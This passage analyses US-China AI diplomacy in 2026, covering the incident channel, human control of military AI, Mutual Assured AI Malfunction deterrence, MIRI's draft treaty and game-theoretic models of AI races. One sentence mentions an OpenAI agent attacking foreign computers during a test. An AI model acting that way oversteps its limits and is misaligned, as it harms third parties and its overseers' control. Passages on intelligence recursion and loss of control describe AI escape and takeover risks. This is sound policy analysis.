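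Talks of this kind give each government a better picture of its rival, which it can use either to regulate AI or to compete for the lead. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who supports dialogue as "self-preservation". She wants it to show Washington where China is succeeding and failing in AI, including weaknesses that the United States might exploit. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said in July that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow.

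Trump lowered expectations on the morning of Xi Jinping's welcome at the White House. He said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By that account, the two rivals agreed not to restrain each other. But Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi said the same day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. It also reports that he described their economic competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers.

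The summit produced slightly more than Trump had suggested. Both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet next in November.

Each government published its own list of results, and the lists differ slightly. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and had created a dialogue of that name, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026). The Chinese side called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the name used in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. That article, from a Chinese state media supplement, also reports Xi's call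 for dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI. The difference in names matters little by itself, but if the governments could not settle on a name, they had probably not settled harder definitions, such as what counts as an incident.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. It is unclear whether an agent's attack on foreign computers during a test, like the one by OpenAI's agent in July, would qualify.

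Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The link gave them a faster way to clear up misunderstandings, but it didn't slow the arms race. Over the next two decades or so, the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000.

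### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes them at length. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. But he wanted Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, and he made no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observes.

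These exchanges could still affect what a government decides. In the worked example, a government tests for three months but gives up testing if its rival does. If it wrongly believes the rival has stopped, it will drop its own tests needlessly. An honest exchange about testing would correct the mistake and restore the three months of testing.

Better information about the rival would not lead the government to wait six months. At *c* = 1 the government is right that it loses ground with each extra month of waiting, and knowing more about the rival doesn't change that. Only a limit on both sides lowers *c* to 0.3. Better information can also increase the pressure to hurry, if a government learns that its rival is closer behind, or less careful, than it had thought.

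### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

Bessent described the main AI result to CNBC the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the interview.

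Beijing's version was broader and vaguer. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented this as something Xi had told Trump, rather than as a rule both men had accepted. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The best evidence for the agreement is therefore the word of one American official, which China's published account neither confirms nor contradicts.

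Even if Bessent's account is accurate, it is unclear whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. President Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that agreement in its written account of the meeting. Bessent's version covers far more operations but has less written documentation.

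This is the closest thing to a shared limit that the two governments discussed in 2026. It could matter in war, where each side has a reason to let machines decide because machines are faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends if there are no clear limits. If each side trusted the other to keep people in the process, neither would have to give up human control to keep pace.

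But the agreement governs how armies use AI. It does not limit what developers train or release, so a month's testing still sets a developer back as much as before. Bessent told CNBC that the rule had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American developers had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

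Trump described a second result, which some reports have overstated. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails. But according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian article citing Reuters, Trump told NBC only that both men thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When the interviewer asked what those would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. At the APEC summit, Trump also declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His position had shifted somewhat since September, when he wanted to leave everything as it was, but he had not named any measure that either country would take.

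Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its four points cover strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

Meanwhile the incident channel seemed to be making slow progress. In September the White House had announced that the two countries would establish it. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and said it was still unclear what this would cover and how it would work. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

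The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). The United States has cut back the summit's wider agenda, and people involved see it mainly as a backdrop for that meeting, as Patrick reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). The unfinished business from Shenzhen mostly concerns trade. Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction still need final approval, and a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

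### Equal limits for unequal rivals

The superpowers were roughly equal in 1972, so the same ceiling affected both in much the same way. In frontier AI, the United States is ahead. If both countries stopped where they are, it would keep its lead, and Salib expects China to refuse any such deal. If both could instead advance to a fixed level of capability, China would have time to catch up while American developers waited at the ceiling. The United States would then give up the lead its officials say they need.

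The governments' statements show how far apart they are on this. In September both presidents endorsed a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said in Washington that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times supplement. Two months later Bessent insisted on keeping the lead, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's statement.

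Nuclear diplomacy has run into the same difficulty. Trump used the September summit to argue for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China. China has long declined such talks, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

A leader might accept an equal limit if it expected to lose its lead anyway, or if it came to fear its own models more than its rival's. It could also offer the follower something in return for its consent. Salib proposes using chip controls to bargain in this way, but the United States tightened those controls just before Shenzhen and offered no terms for relaxing them.

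Matched testing standards may be the easiest limit for the United States and China to agree on while China is behind. If each country adds three months of testing to every new model, the gap between them stays about the same, and China can keep trying to close it. Because the tests would delay only a model's release, they would do little about dangers that arise during training. Both governments would also have to change their own rules first, since China's compulsory tests focus on content and Trump's June order left American tests voluntary.

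## The view that restraint must be imposed from outside

Any agreement between rivals depends on governments keeping their word while they still want to win. People who doubt that governments will do so have drawn two opposite conclusions. Some argue that states should rely on threats, so that any state close to dominance through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Others argue that frontier AI needs a body with authority over the competitors, as air traffic control has over airlines.

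### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made the case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent superiority. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

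Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why a rival would go that far. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that let it disarm everyone else, including nuclear powers, and nobody could rely on its promise not to use them. The most likely route to that position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. People could also easily lose control of the process, so even allies would have reason to want it stopped. They think states could disrupt a recursion for now, because frontier training needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, the chips come through a fragile supply chain, and most developers have lax security.

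A rival would respond in steps, starting with covert interference and moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to tell each other in advance what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. They also advise against fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival sees a bid for dominance.

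MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests, because a state threatens to act before its rival succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The ability to sabotage a rival could ease a government's goal conflict without any agreement. In the worked example on testing, *c* was 1, and 0.7 of that was ground lost to the rival. If the government could undo half of whatever the rival gained, the 0.7 would fall to 0.35 and *c* to 0.65, which is low enough for six months of testing to become the best choice. (This leaves out the cost of the sabotage, including what the rival might do in return.)

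However, a rival would be a poor safety controller. It could damage a project but not test or repair it, and it would know less about the project than almost anyone involved. It would also be guarding mainly against domination, so it would have little reason to intervene against a careless developer in a country far behind until that developer came close to a recursion.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

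*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, tests the idea against the usual conditions for deterrence. One condition is a red line that both sides can recognise and that the other side must cross to do the unwanted thing. A recursion makes a poor red line because AI takes over research gradually, and it would be hard to name the day on which its help becomes a recursion. An earlier line would catch ordinary products, because a model that is better at writing software is probably better at AI research too.

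In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence is clearer on both counts. A country may own warheads but not launch them, and its enemies can see a launch coming. Jason Ross Arnold similarly objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states see little of each other's AI projects, so a sudden jump in ability could surprise them.

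Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But a recursion would be harder to notice than a national blackout, because it would take place on a company's own computers. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, but MIRI thinks it could happen too quickly for that.

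States could learn more about rival AI projects by inspecting each other's data centres, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow this. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, so states can base deterrence on what those agencies find and add inspections later.

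Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An AI developer can restart from a saved copy of its model. MIRI's essay mentions tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. The RAND Corporation's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat would deter a state from continuing its programme, because it would lose as much by giving the programme up as by having a rival destroy it.

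Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They argue that MAIM would still help, because such a state would have to spend money on defences instead of research. Delay is also enough to produce the effect on *c* described above, since falling behind does less harm if the rival's gains are temporary. It is less clear that delay would deter a government that believes winning the race would bring permanent dominance.

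To deter a government like that, a rival might have to threaten things other than its AI projects, which is when MAIM becomes most dangerous. A RAND researcher writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry out the required strikes without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

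A government might also attack on bad intelligence and destroy a harmless data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race for superintelligence, and that agreed steps and better information would reduce it. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine that called for it. But they also want states to accept sabotage more readily as self-defence, and a government that expects others to accept an attack has one less reason to hold back.

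### The draft agreement on superintelligence

MIRI proposes setting limits much earlier, on the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs, because outsiders can count them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium along these lines, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's own draft is far more detailed. It is one of three recent proposals for an international AI authority, and the three differ greatly in how much power they would give it.

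| Proposal | What it could order | Who would enforce it | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | No large training runs, a pause in smaller ones, chips moved to monitored sites | The United States and China, with other members | It gets no AI chips, then faces sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack |
| Hassabis's standards body, 2026 | Tests before release, voluntary at first | The US government | Probably little, unless its developers want American customers |
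| China's World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Nothing binding among its announced tasks | Its members, if they choose | It stays outside |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that member countries stop developing superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many, so the ban would cover training runs of a size developers had already completed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve in writing before training began. Nobody could keep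 more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, though its authors admit that restricting such research is normally a bad idea. They do so because this research has been cutting the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require reporting.

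A country that stayed out would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

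Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give away the American lead and that no government is yet willing to sign it. The draft agreement starts from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the book makes a much thinner case for its further claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that states need it now. Scher and colleagues try to fill that gap. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, and they warn that with each year of waiting, more chips spread around the world that inspectors would have to find. These are good reasons for a shared limit and an early start, but they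 don't show that the limit has to be a ban that may last for decades. Whether such a ban is needed depends on how hard superintelligence would be to control.

### Hassabis's watchdog and China's organisation

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a milder plan in July 2026. He proposed an American regulator, as Kellerman notes in *AI*, though the headline of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) makes it sound international. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices Wall Street and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Developers would give the new body their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. According to The Star's *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog* (2026), this step would become compulsory once the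 tests proved reliable, and the rules would cover any frontier model, wherever its developer was based. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the testers found a major risk.

Hassabis had said a year earlier that countries needed to cooperate more on AI rules but that this was "difficult" in the current geopolitical climate (Geo News, *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*, 2025). An American body is easier to start, and he hopes other countries will accept it later. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also want the United States to set the terms, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

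Such a body could control developers, including foreign ones that want to sell in America, but it would have no power over the American government, which would supervise it and could tell it to be lenient when China seemed close to catching up. The Chinese government would have little reason to let a rival's regulator decide when Chinese models were ready.

Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries among the signatories. The body is outside the United Nations system, according to Caixin Global (2026), although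 the UN's secretary-general attended the signing.

Chinese officials have described the World AI Cooperation Organization more as a place to cooperate than to regulate. When China proposed it, a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) expected it to help countries innovate and to unleash AI's "unlimited potential". Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances. An organisation built on that principle can spread good practice, but it does not resolve each government's conflict between regulating AI and racing to lead it.

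### The same conflict one level up

Even a much stronger body would face a regress, because the states that control AI development, which it is supposed to control, would have to create it, fund it and let its inspectors in. A government that wants to win the race would consider that aim when deciding whether to join and, later, whether to obey. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* notes that nobody outside an AI company can enforce the safety policies it writes for itself. The same would be true of promises that the most powerful states make to a body they run.

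MIRI's draft agreement would give the governments being restrained control over enforcement. An executive council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. They would fund the technical staff, appoint and dismiss the director, and each hold a veto over the staff's decisions. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of the whole council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The council would also need consensus to find either country in breach.

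This would be a real authority for smaller countries. Against the two leading states, the draft's last resort is the clause on Protective Actions, which lets a member act on its own evidence and has the council review the action afterwards. MIRI relies on the same threat as Hendrycks, but improves on his version by having everyone agree beforehand on a numerical limit and on when an attack is legitimate.

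The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that some states would stay out of an AI agreement or leave it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left and built weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty is still generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. That would be a success for most technologies, but they think a single superintelligence built outside an AI agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

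### What delegation can still do

Supporters of an international body can accept the regress and reply that the body can be useful without being above states, as long as it makes the expected penalty for cheating larger than the gain. In the worked example, a government that secretly cut its testing from six months to three, while its rival kept to six, was better off by 0.5 units. A penalty of more than 0.5 would remove the temptation if it were certain to be imposed. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 1. States could impose either penalty without a world government, but they would have to be willing to do so when cheating was discovered, and a state may hesitate to punish a powerful trading partner.

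Treaty drafters have tried to overcome that hesitation by changing what happens when members disagree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI models its proposed inspections on this convention but reverses the rule, so that a single objection on the council can stop an inspection. The convention's stronger rule has had little testing, because no member demanded such an inspection in its first 25 years.

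Governments have used an automatic penalty at least once. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a participant to start a 30-day countdown, after which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China declared the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, and nobody could make them apply them.

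Scher and colleagues mention a penalty that would not depend on anyone's cooperation after a violation. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, and either side could then permanently shut down the other's clusters. A country that broke the agreement would have much to lose. But either country could also use the switches as a weapon in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, and a government would have to accept that risk before it signed.

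Other parts of the draft would make a change of mind slow and public. Trump cut the testing window from 90 days to 30 on his own, but loosening a limit under the draft would require both leading states to agree. Without that agreement, a government in a hurry would have to give notice, dismantle its data centres and explain itself, or else cheat and risk discovery. A government that values safety now but expects to be tempted later might sign for that reason. Delegation offers much less to a government that already puts winning first, because it will not join.

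### Washington and Beijing on global rules

Trump has ruled out joining anything of the kind. At the United Nations in September 2026, he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global regulation at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, in front of its chair, Xi Jinping, and added, "we won't allow that to happen," according to The Daily Jagran (2026). In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" which people had to manage very carefully, but he wanted no outside body to decide how the United States should do so.

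Beijing's public position is nearly the reverse. In Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has also offered developing countries open-source models and help in building their own AI, which could win China influence over the rules whether or not those rules make anyone safer.

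China is behind in the race, so it has less to lose from global limits, but its government has not offered to accept outside authority either. On 23 September its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework". If every rule needed consensus, China could veto any limit on its own developers.

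## What the race pays and how close it is

Neither the US nor the Chinese government will let an outside body decide how fast it develops AI, so each has to decide for itself whether to hold back. That decision depends on what it expects to gain by winning, how likely it thinks an accident is, and what it expects its rival to do. In the worked example on testing, the governments were already racing, and the only question was how careful one should be. A second example can show when a government does better not to race.

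### Two states and a prize

Suppose two equally capable states can each race to build a very powerful AI system or hold back. If they race, the winner gains 10 units and the loser loses 5. If both hold back, each gains 6, because AI still brings benefits, only later. If there is an accident, each state loses 50, whichever caused it. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

A state that races alone wins unless there is an accident. If the accident risk is *p*, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 10 − 60*p*. It would get 6 by holding back, so racing is no longer the better choice once *p* reaches (10 − 6)/(10 + 50), about 6.7 per cent. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the accident risk is higher because each hurries the other.

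| What a state gets if | *p* = 3% (5% if both race) | *p* = 10% (15% if both race) |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| it races and its rival holds back | 8.2 | 4 |
| it holds back and its rival races | −6.4 | −9.5 |
| both race | −0.1 | −5.4 |

At the lower risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8.2 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and −0.1 instead of −6.4 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end up with −0.1, although each would have got 6 if neither had raced.

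At the higher risk, a state still does better to race if its rival races, but not if its rival holds back. This is a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer to hold back together and only doubt about each other prevents it. With these figures, a state should hold back if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will too. With *p* at 10 per cent, a state should hold back whatever its rival does once the risk of a joint race passes about 23 per cent.

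The two columns differ only in accident risk, and governments act on the risk they believe in. Suppose one government believes the lower figures and the other believes the higher ones. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would rather hold back, but races because it expects the first to. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks disastrous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar danger as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

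Well-informed people could put the risk above or below the 6.7 per cent line. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. But in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. These estimates are for AI in general, not one state's project, so a government can't simply put them into the formula.

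The highest accident risk at which racing is worthwhile also depends on the value of winning. If winning were worth 20 instead of 10, racing alone would be worthwhile up to an accident risk of 20 per cent. If it were worth 7, the limit would be 1.8 per cent. A government that expects to dominate the world will therefore accept risks that make no sense for one that expects a somewhat larger software industry.

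Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly questions whether AI development is an arms race. People in AI say they are racing and behave that way, but she doubts that going fast is good for them, even on selfish grounds. If it isn't, the situation is not clearly an arms race.

### When a pause is the selfish choice

Roussel and colleagues built a more general model of the same choice, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Each of two states either races, accepting a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe win has a payoff of 1. The stable outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and, most of all, how bad a catastrophe would be.

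For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, which they call Trust. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the race stays winner-takes-all but the uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less certain advantage.

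Roussel and colleagues present this as an argument that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, but the pause in their formulas is milder than a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins, but does so safely. The model therefore shows that rivals may both prefer slow, careful development to racing, not that they would both prefer to stop. It also assumes that a state can make development perfectly safe by slowing down.

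They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit that November. Trump has since rescinded the order and called the companies' fears a hoax. Public and expert concern can evidently grow while the government in office becomes less worried, and only the government's belief affects the outcome in the model.

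### Knowing how strong the rival is

In formal models of technology races, more information about a rival does not necessarily calm a race driven by fear of that rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the earliest such model for AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

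Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2, which makes differences in capability matter fairly strongly.

| | No team knows anyone's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities also makes it more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close. In a two-team race with enmity *e* = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

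Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions at low enmity, where sharing information can make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a much larger exception by dropping the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team sometimes gets lucky, so they made the chance of winning rise gradually with a team's lead. The "decisiveness" of a race is how steeply that chance rises.

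In their model, information has two opposite effects. If rivals learn that they are close, they cut corners. If they learn that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to gamble and the leader has room to be careful. The first effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with high enmity, open information was safer until decisiveness reached about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65 per cent chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the same lead guarantees a win.

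Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate how information about a rival can either prevent a race or intensify it. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40, but by 1965 it had built more than a thousand. Reliable information might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, however, intensified the race in space by showing that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The United States gave its own satellite programme priority and, after one failed attempt, reached orbit within four months.

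These cases don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate its predictions. The missile case is also about how many weapons a country built, not how carelessly it built them.

In both models, a race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, but governments and developers can't go back to knowing so little. The practical disagreement is over how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search for an idea that works. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Developers get fairly dependable gains from more computing power, but new training methods have also surprised them.

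Their basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Another version, in which the loser's carelessness counts as much as the winner's, suits AI better than nuclear bombs, because a developer in second place can also lose control of its AI. In this version, when enmity is at its maximum, states that don't know their capabilities choose only half as much safety as in the basic model, unless the race was mild enough for total safety. A careful state's precautions slow it just as much as before, but it controls only half the risk.

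These models deal with what governments know about capability, so none of them helps much in deciding whether a government should reveal its safety practices, such as how long it tests each AI model. A government that learns its rival is careful has less reason to hurry, whereas learning that its rival is strong can give it more reason to hurry or less.

### When safer technology makes a race riskier

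Safety improvements, like information, can backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which each state decides in each period whether to deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. A state that deploys chooses between more powerful and safer versions. They found that making a risky version safer can increase the overall danger, because states that would have waited become willing to use it. They call this risk compensation.

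The two-state example works the same way. Suppose both states believe the higher risk figures and trust each other enough to hold back, so the accident risk is zero. Researchers then make the technology safer, cutting the risks from 10 and 15 per cent to 3 and 5. Each state now does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and the accident risk rises from zero to 5 per cent. If the states had already been racing, the same discovery would have cut the risk from 15 per cent to 5.

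Stafford and colleagues likewise found that the effect fades. Once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk, and this point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile.

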